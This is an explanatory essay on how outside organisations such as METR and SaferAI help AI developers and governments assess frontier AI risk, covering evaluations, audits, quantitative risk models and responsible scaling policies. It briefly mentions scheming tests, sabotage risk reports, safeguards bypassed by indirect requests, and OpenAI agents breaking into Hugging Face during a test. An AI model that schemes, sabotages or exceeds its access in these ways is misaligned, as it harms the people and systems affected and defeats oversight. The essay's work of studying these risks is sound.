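# Advising AI developers and governments on risk assessment for frontier AI

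## What outside organisations do for AI developers and regulators

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, known as developers, also do most of the work of judging how dangerous they are. Most large developers have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do if the results are bad. These risks include help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape the control of the people running them.

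A small number of outside organisations work alongside the developers. They help design tests, run their own, criticise the developers' reasoning and publish what they find. Some also advise governments on the same questions. Advising a company on how to write a test is quite different from checking its claims, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on the result.

### The steps of a risk assessment

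A risk assessment starts with an account of how harm could happen and ends with a decision about a model. The example here is biological weapons, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, also uses in its report on third-party assessments. The details and numbers that follow are made up.

The developer begins with a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources. Suppose a lone amateur with some university biology, a rented laboratory and a year to work wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. The general science is in textbooks, but the developer's biologists say that the bench work stops such people, because they cannot tell why an experiment has failed. An AI model that could reliably explain the failure would remove that obstacle.

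The developer runs a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do under stated conditions. It writes a hundred questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and puts them to the model. A model trained to refuse such questions would score close to zero, but the score would mean little because somebody may later find a way round the refusals. The testers therefore use *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. They use a version with little safety training, give it reference material and let it try each question several times. Under these conditions, it answers 62 of the hundred.

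Whether 62 is a lot depends on the *threshold*, the level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will act. This developer's framework puts it at the average score of working virologists, who get 55, so the model is over. (A threshold that the developer picked after seeing the score would be worthless, because it could always pick 65.)

The developer now needs a *safeguard*, a measure that keeps the capability away from the amateur in the threat model. Examples include further training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and checking who gets an account. Safeguards also need testing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially and leaves the harmful capability within reach, and that a safeguard that stops a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

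The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the model. Suppose specialists hired to break the filter got through three times in two hundred attempts, and each success took two days. No score can settle whether that risk is acceptable, so somebody at the company has to judge how an amateur compares with a hired specialist, and then release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

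The Forum divides the process into two stages. A capability assessment tests whether a model crosses a threshold, and a mitigation assessment tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can help with both. For example, the hundred questions might measure general microbiology and barely test the step that holds amateurs back, and the people who wrote them are not in the best position to notice.

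### The parties

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold the model and nearly all the evidence about it, and they make the final decision. Regulators have legal powers over developers; the main example is the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Government institutes, chiefly the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models but do not license them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits both institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

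METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It says it studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. SaferAI, a French non-profit, works on risk management and on quantifying AI risks. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave.

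### Purposes and services

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In *confirmation*, an assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning the tests or by reviewing how the developer designed them and drew conclusions from them. In *robustness* work, the assessor examines the same safety claim in a different way, using methods it chooses itself or deliberately trying to break the safeguards. In *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists to write the hundred questions.

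This list is useful, but it explains why a company might want outside organisations involved, as one would expect from an association of AI developers. It does not establish how much a third party can conclude from their work. To judge that, it helps to ask who set the question, what evidence the organisation saw, what it produced and who may rely on it. The answers distinguish four kinds of service.

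| Service | Who sets the question | Evidence seen | What comes out | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on method | The developer or government that wants help | Whatever the client shares, sometimes only public documents | Suggestions, comments, templates | The client, at its own risk |
| Methodology review | Usually the developer, through the claim it has made | Test designs, results and arguments, often confidential | A written opinion on the method or the reasoning | The developer, and outsiders if the reviewer publishes |
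| Capability evaluation | The assessor, or the developer if it ordered the test | The model itself, with whatever access the developer grants | Scores and an interpretation of them | Anyone who accepts the test conditions, for the version tested |
| Audit | A standard that exists before the work begins | Non-public records, systems and staff | A finding on whether claims are true and practices meet the standard | Outsiders who cannot check for themselves |

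Advisers on method leave it to others to judge whether a model is dangerous. In the biological case, an adviser might tell the developer to replace textbook questions with failed experiments, and to test a version of the model that does not refuse. The developer may decline this advice. Alongside the developers' frameworks collected in *Published company policies*, METR offers example frameworks of its own, but warns that they are illustrative and do not represent recommendations. It also invites developers who are considering such a policy to get in touch.

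In a methodology review, an outside reviewer examines how a developer tests or reasons, without repeating the tests. A reviewer of the hundred questions would ask whether they measure the ability that leads to harm (construct validity), whether they leave out some kinds of user or task, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. The Forum separately lists a holistic review, in which the reviewer follows the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. This is also done on paper, so it belongs under the same service.

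A reviewer who only reads cannot find mistakes made while the tests ran, as the Forum acknowledges. The Forum also observes that these reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. But a reviewer whose comments go into the design is also giving advice. For example, the entry in METR's *Updates* for its methodology review of OpenAI's gpt-oss covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

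In a capability evaluation, the assessor tests the model itself. For example, it might write its own questions about failed experiments and get a score of 74 where the developer got 62, which would suggest that the developer's elicitation was weak. How much the assessor can show depends on its access to the model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. They also found that assessments were done once, and that companies often changed their systems afterwards without giving the assessors access again.

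Who chose the test also matters. If the developer ordered it for internal use, which is supplementation, the assessor has answered the developer's question, and outsiders learn little from a reassuring score about questions the developer didn't ask. Even a good test's score doesn't show whether the developer did what it promised in its framework.

An audit is a check by an independent party of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it, and assessment as any activity that involves verification or evaluation. In their definition, an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically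 examines a company to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

An auditor of the biological case would check whether the version that scored 62 was the one on sale, whether the figure of 55 was in the framework before the test, whether the filter ran for every customer, and what information the decision-makers had. Most of this evidence has to come from logs, minutes and interviews rather than from the model.

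The Forum's report expressly excludes auditing, and Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in her own name, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

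Her objection seems right about audits meant to certify that a model is safe from loss of control, since nobody can certify that if nobody knows how to measure it. It seems much weaker against audits of whether a company ran the tests its framework promises and acted on the results. An auditor could still establish that, and Brundage and colleagues count a company's own stated policies among the standards to audit against. However, a company with a weak framework can pass this second kind of audit.

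### METR as a test of the distinctions

METR does so many of these things that it does not fit neatly into this scheme. In autumn 2026, METR said on its website that it advises AI developers and governments on implementing risk assessment methods, such as safety frameworks. The site also listed 22 risk assessments, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen models), had no company involvement, which is possible because anyone can download those models.

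METR has given advice for almost as long as it has tested models. In September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it published a description of responsible scaling policies, an early form of safety framework. According to its *Careers* page, METR helped to propose this approach, which most major developers have since adopted, and has contributed to two standards for evaluation methodology, STREAM and AEF-1. It also has a contract to assist the European AI Office with its technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. By November 2026, METR had removed the sentence about advising from its home page, where it now describes its work as informing the public but still mentions its assistance to the AI Office.

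The oldest entry in the list of assessments is METR's March 2023 work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, a post that was online by November 2024, METR wrote that people should not consider it to have audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

Its reasons fit the table's columns fairly well. On evidence, METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's own account, which the post quotes, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the test) and did not have the final version, which had improved on some of the limitations of earlier versions. On reliance, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal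 expectation that its findings would inform release decisions. METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluations, and that it could succeed at that without being an auditor.

The later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are harder to classify. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts for its review, along with other materials. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In both reviews, Anthropic chose the claim to be assessed, and METR published an opinion on the argument for it.

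Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that frontier AI auditing does not yet exist, unless the lowest level falls short of the full definition. Three METR employees are among the paper's 48 authors, though according to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. METR calls its work an external review, which seems the better label. The review used non-public evidence to test a claim, as an audit does, but there is no accepted standard for how much evidence a company needs before it may call such a risk "very low", so METR had to judge that for itself.

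Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In May 2026, METR published a review of this argument and then an updated version, which covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its report. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. This finding concerns Anthropic's argument, so the risk could still be very low, and a regulator who cited the review as evidence of high risk would be overstating what METR found.

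METR chose the questions itself for some of its recent work. It designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and sent the participating companies a draft to notify them, without asking for their approval. In November 2026 it published another review of what Anthropic had written about automated research, together with its own assessment of the company, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes in some detail. For the assessment, METR used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks and interviews with staff to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give,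 and METR's team did not entirely agree among themselves.

METR called its access to the data unprecedented, but its assessment was not an audit because there was no standard for Anthropic to meet. The assessment was closest to a capability evaluation, though it measured a company's rate of progress rather than a single model. The depth of an organisation's access therefore does not by itself determine which service it has performed.

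Incident investigations do not fit the table because they start from something that has already happened, and need neither a threshold nor a claim by the developer. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR has since started investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. Governments also want this kind of evidence. On 30 September, METR's president told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

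Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. An "auditor" working on those terms may in practice be doing a methodology review.

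## From test result to recommendation

In the biological example, the model scored 62 and the virologists scored 55. One adviser could take that as a reason to sell the model to laboratories, and another as a reason to keep it from the public. The score supports neither recommendation without further assumptions.

A high score can also be a poor guide to what people achieve with a model's help. Frontier models outperform experts on some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on lab experience, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus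 from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. But the AI group got further through the procedures, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

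An adviser who had seen only the benchmark scores would probably have expected a much larger effect. To get from a score to a recommendation, the adviser needs a threat model, because the score matters only if the model is good at the step that holds people back. If the amateur cannot obtain the materials, better troubleshooting changes little. The adviser also needs an allowance for weak elicitation, since a patient group with better tools might get more out of the model than the developer's testers did. (Beginners may get much less. Two in five of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at.)

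The next step is to estimate the harm, in deaths or money, for the cases where somebody succeeds. The adviser then has to compare the result with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that somebody has decided to accept. Finally, the adviser needs a decision rule for uncertain estimates, since the best guess may fall below the tolerance while the pessimistic end of the range lies above it.

Developers' safety frameworks tend to reduce all of this to one threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that such thresholds apply to what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. The same score could correspond to very different levels of risk, depending on who wants to misuse the model and what other obstacles they face.

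### SaferAI's framework

SaferAI proposed in February 2025 that developers write these assumptions down in advance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow heavily from nuclear power and aviation. They criticize AI developers' policies for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance. Without one, they argue, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind.

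Under the framework, a developer first looks for risks in the existing literature and through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed. The developer then works out how each serious risk could lead to harm. Next, it sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year, and translates that tolerance into two kinds of measurement.

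A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a benchmark score. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass them. The developer sets a pair of thresholds, one for each indicator. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

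*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example using Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must keep its security at level 3 on a published scale to hold the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the risk tolerance determine the third. The developer would need better security at the same score if its tolerance were stricter, and would have to stop at a lower score if its security were worse.

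In practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so they can most easily vary how capable they let the model become. If the safeguards cannot reach their threshold, the framework requires the developer to pause development until they can.

Campos and colleagues would get the 60% from experts. For example, a panel could work out which hacking task a model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. This would tie each task to an estimate of real-world risk. The threshold of 55 in the biological example only compares the model with virologists, and nobody has worked out how much more likely an attack becomes when a model matches them.

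The framework also requires evaluations to estimate the upper end of what a model can do, with evaluators trying at least as hard to elicit its capabilities as a likely attacker would. Developers should do most of the risk modelling before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. Independent third parties should vet the evaluation protocols and be able to run their own tests.

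The weak point is the link between the thresholds and the tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that existing quantitative methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The framework included a place for every number, but in early 2025 there was no reliable way to determine the most important ones.

### Building a risk model

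SaferAI's researchers took up that problem in a group of papers in December 2025. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores as inputs to a *risk model*. A risk model takes a threat model, which lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and adds estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is. They describe techniques from other industries for laying out the steps and making the estimates.

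In a *fault tree*, the analyst starts with the bad outcome and works backwards. To produce the pathogen, for example, the amateur needs a laboratory, materials and a working procedure, and could get help with the procedure from an experienced accomplice or an AI model. If every step is necessary, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%. If either of two independent routes would be enough, the analyst works out the chance that both fail and subtracts it from one. Two routes at 10% each give 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

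An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event, such as the release of the model, and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. For example, one branch point is whether the filter stops the amateur's request. If it doesn't, the next is whether the check on new accounts catches him. Each path ends in an outcome, which may be harmless or disastrous.

A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two around one critical event, such as the amateur getting instructions that work. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the analyst marks each safeguard on the path it blocks. This makes it easy to see, for example, when a developer has many ways to prevent the event but none to limit the damage afterwards.

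The diagrams still need numbers, and for new dangers there are few records to take them from. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of asking specialists instead. In the version Murray and colleagues use, the experts make estimates on their own, discuss them and revise them, and the researchers then combine the revised figures. The questions link a test to a step in the risk model. For example, if a given task were the hardest an AI model could do, how likely would a criminal group with access to the model be to develop a certain kind of malware? The experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible.

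A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and the field in question. In one small check of whether reviewers pay attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he disputed all three.

*Monte Carlo simulation* carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. The analyst gives each unknown a range of values instead of a single number, and a computer draws a value from each range and calculates the resulting risk. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst can see how often the calculated risk exceeds the tolerance.

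A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. It is useful when one cause affects several steps. For example, a skilled attacker is better at both breaking in and avoiding detection, so treating those steps as unrelated would give the wrong answer. The analyst can also update the network with new evidence, such as a new evaluation result.

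### A worked calculation

In the illustrative calculation below, the uplift (the factor by which AI raises someone's chance of success) comes from the laboratory trial, and every other number is made up. The calculation uses the method of Murray and colleagues, who multiply how often people try something by how likely they are to succeed and by the harm if they do. To keep it short, the calculation treats all successes as equally harmful and counts them.

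Suppose people make 20 attempts a year at some kind of misuse, and 5% succeed without AI. That gives 20 × 0.05 = 1 expected success a year. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely. Under their statistical model, there was a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.74 and 2.62. Multiplying by these figures gives 1.42 expected successes a year with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

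Now suppose the tolerance is 2 successes a year. The central estimate is within that tolerance but the upper bound exceeds it, so the advice depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate must not exceed 2 | 1.42 | Release |
| The upper bound must not exceed 2 | 2.62 | Hold back or strengthen the safeguards |
| The chance of exceeding 2 must be below 20% | About 13% | Release |
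| The chance of exceeding 2 must be below 10% | About 13% | Hold back or strengthen the safeguards |

(The 13% is an approximation based on the published interval and assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The developer therefore has to set its rule in advance, as it does with its threshold.

An adviser can also work backwards from the regulator's tolerance to how good the safeguards need to be, as SaferAI's framework does. Suppose a cautious regulator has a tolerance of 2, and the safeguards deny AI help to 40% of the people who attempt misuse. If those people then do as well as they would have done without AI, the upper bound falls to (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 2.62), or 1.97, which is just within the tolerance. The regulator's control threshold would then be blocking 40% of attempts.

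The made-up numbers matter as much as the measured one. A more helpful model might attract more people, and with 29 attempts a year instead of 20, even the central estimate exceeds the tolerance. The same happens if a little over 7% of attempts succeed without AI, instead of 5%. If the number of attempts could plausibly be anything from 10 to 40, and the success rate without AI anything from 2.5% to 10%, the range for expected successes widens to roughly 0.4 to 4.5, and the chance of exceeding the tolerance about doubles, to 27%. This again assumes bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and also that the three uncertainties are unrelated.

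Whoever sets the tolerance has to decide whether it applies to the average or to any single year. Even if successes average 1.42 a year, 20 independent attempts a year would produce three or more successes in about one year in six.

### What the trial can and cannot support

The trial measured novices doing laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025, not carrying out attacks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to find. They did each task separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Multiplying an attacker's success rate by 1.42 assumes that AI would help with a whole attack in the same proportion as it helped a novice with one task, which the trial does not establish.

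The estimate could also be too low for the attackers who matter most. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and other people may be much better at getting help from it. Models have also improved since, and an attacker could connect them to specialised tools. An adviser on catastrophic misuse usually wants an estimate of worst-case risk, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate as one.

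The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The 1.42 comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards for this reason, and an adviser could take other figures from the trial. The same statistical model gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The raw results for those tasks give 0.79, which would mean that AI made misuse rarer. The trial's 1.32 for a sequence of three tasks is also a reason not to cube 1.42 on the grounds that an attack needs three such tasks in a row. That calculation gives 2.9, which is far above the tolerance.

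The trial was still a careful one. It was large for its kind, the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and those who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. Yet even a careful study answers a narrower question than the one an adviser faces.

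### The dispute over numbers

If good evidence leaves this much uncertainty, it is fair to ask whether anyone should quantify AI risk. This matters in practice because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling by developers.

Supporters say that numbers expose assumptions. Someone who thinks that 20 attempts a year is absurd can substitute another figure and see whether the advice changes. They can't do that with the word "low", as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays level, its developers have to explain why, whereas few outcomes would clearly disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

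Touzet and colleagues cite the example of nuclear power. American engineers first estimated the probabilities of complex reactor accidents systematically in 1975. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island arose from a chain of equipment failures and human errors, which the new methods could represent but older ones had struggled to predict. This is a good argument for drawing trees that show how failures combine. It is weaker support for the numbers in AI risk models, because nuclear engineers can base theirs on tests of pumps and valves and counts of how often they fail.

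Critics say that the inputs are too weak and that the precision is misleading. Supporters concede much of this. In a post on the forum LessWrong calling for more risk modelling, Jan and Charbel accept that there are no data on unprecedented catastrophes, and that experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) disagree by a factor of about a hundred. In the worked calculation, a disagreement that large over the number of attempts a year, such as 2 versus 200, would put the answer at either 0.14 or 14.

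Jan and Charbel reply that AI will probably keep improving gradually, so researchers can measure the important capabilities as they develop. These measurements might give some warning of a dangerous new capability, but they do little to establish how many people would use it.

SaferAI's use of its own method shows how weak inputs can distort a result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. The public data on ordinary attacks were poor because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack. To get estimates for all nine kinds, the researchers prompted AI models to act as experts.

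The results suggested that current AI raises the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowers it in the other two, espionage by a top-level state attacker and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder attackers. But they also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which by itself lowered the averages. A reader who saw only the final figures could conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from the cyber study at this stage.

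The method will also probably underestimate the total risk if a few rare disasters do most of the damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about the average and leave out much of the variation around it. They recommend modelling rare disasters separately.

Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look exact. One benefit that Jan and Charbel list illustrates the danger. They write that a risk model would let campaigners say that publishing a certain AI model will kill 10,000 people "in expectation". Anyone who repeats that sentence leaves out the range and the assumptions, which were the main reason for having numbers.

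According to Touzet and colleagues, the United States Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to produce evidence that others can check, such as measurements and test records. This approach would be hard to copy for frontier AI because a hull has a known depth that it must withstand, while nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. Others have proposed a compromise in which analysts place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, as the British government does in its National Risk Register.

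The critics are right that these figures are not yet reliable enough for deciding whether to release a model, so it would be a mistake to treat a result of 1.9 against a tolerance of 2 as a pass. But their objection also applies to verbal ratings, because a developer that calls a risk "very low" is relying on the same poor data about attackers and has made that harder to notice. For now, the numbers seem most useful for finding where experts disagree and for comparing safeguards.

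### Who should set the tolerance

More data would narrow the range in the worked calculation, but would not show whether 2 successes a year is acceptable. Two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about that, because one of them cares more about the model's benefits or has less to lose from an attack. The developer earns money from a release, while most victims of misuse would have had no part in the decision.

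For this reason, Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. They use aviation as their example, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They found that no AI developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind. Developers were still setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders could not tell what it was. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state a tolerance openly, consult the public about it and justify any departure from what other industries accept.

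This would be an improvement, but a company cannot really set the risk tolerance alone. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and no developer controls what its competitors release. At most, a company could decide how to use a share of that total that someone else had assigned to it.

Regulators would still need experts to tell them what a proposed limit would mean in practice, because AI has nothing comparable to aviation's long accident records. But choices that look technical can involve political judgments. In the worked calculation, one success a year happens without any AI, so a limit of two a year on the total allows AI to double the number. The public might see that quite differently from a limit on the harm that AI adds. Somebody also has to decide whether to measure harm in deaths, money or something else.

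Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. They accept that no one can prove this for current AI systems. A government that adopted this rule today would in effect forbid any model that might cause such a harm, and that decision should be made by the government, not its technical advisers.

Whoever sets the tolerance should also set the decision rule, which specifies whether the central estimate or the upper bound has to meet it. A regulator that sets a limit of 2 a year without specifying this leaves the developer to decide whether to release the model. If nobody has set a tolerance or a rule, an adviser can still give conditional advice. The adviser can say that the company can release the model if a central estimate below 2 is enough, but that it should first block at least 40% of misuse attempts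 if the upper bound has to be below 2. An adviser who only tells the company that the model is safe to release has chosen a tolerance on the public's behalf.

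## Advice to AI developers

In the best-documented cases, outside advisers have proposed a kind of policy for any developer to adopt, drafted text for developers to use in their own policies, or reviewed one company's tests and recommended changes. They have not told a developer whether to release a model. A policy idea can spread through the whole industry, but each company decides how to interpret it. Recommendations from a review can be specific enough for outsiders to check which ones the company followed, though they reach only that company.

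### Responsible scaling policies

The best-known idea of this kind is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which METR described in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. In an RSP, a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point releasing models or training more capable ones would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

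METR wanted every RSP to cover five things. The *limits* are the test results that would make it unsafe to go on, such as matching the virologists' score of 55 in the biological example. The *protections* are the measures the developer needs, such as the filter and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. *Evaluation* is how the developer tests for early warning signs. The *response* is what the developer does if the model passes a limit and the protections fall short, and METR wanted developers to be prepared to pause. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can find out whether the developer kept its word, and how the developer avoids changing the policy hastily or in secret.

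METR argued that RSPs should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development would stop where dangerous capabilities appear and continue otherwise. This argument depends heavily on the tests being accurate, so anyone who distrusts them has much less reason to accept the compromise. METR conceded that the science was very new and that it might not be possible to build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

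METR also saw RSPs as practice for regulation, because companies can try out rules and revise them quickly. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after readers objected, it edited the text to clarify that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

It is hard to tell how much of what followed was due to METR's advice. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the company's first RSP to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. METR wrote in the post that it had been consulting with several parties and has since claimed to have introduced the concept, but neither document shows who suggested what.

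The idea spread slowly at first. Eleven months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR counted twelve. In between, companies had been working to fulfil a promise that sixteen of them made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. The timing suggests that this promise influenced most companies more than METR's advice did. Even so, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories with no published framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

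There were still twelve policies in December 2025, when METR updated its comparison. The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how many of them contain each of nine elements. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
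| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out full capabilities | 7 |

Six of the twelve companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Elements that could delay a product are less common than those that leave the company free to choose. Four of the companies set no conditions for halting development.

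METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development.

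SaferAI adapted the criteria from its own framework, which draws on much older industries, so the low scores partly reflect how young AI risk management is. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. But they make a good case that a reader cannot use these policies to predict what a company will do. They suggest that the policies work better as tools for a company's own use than for outsiders to hold it to account.

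The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar verdict in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Five leading companies had published fuller frameworks by then, but the Institute found that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP and dropped its pledge to pause, under which it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

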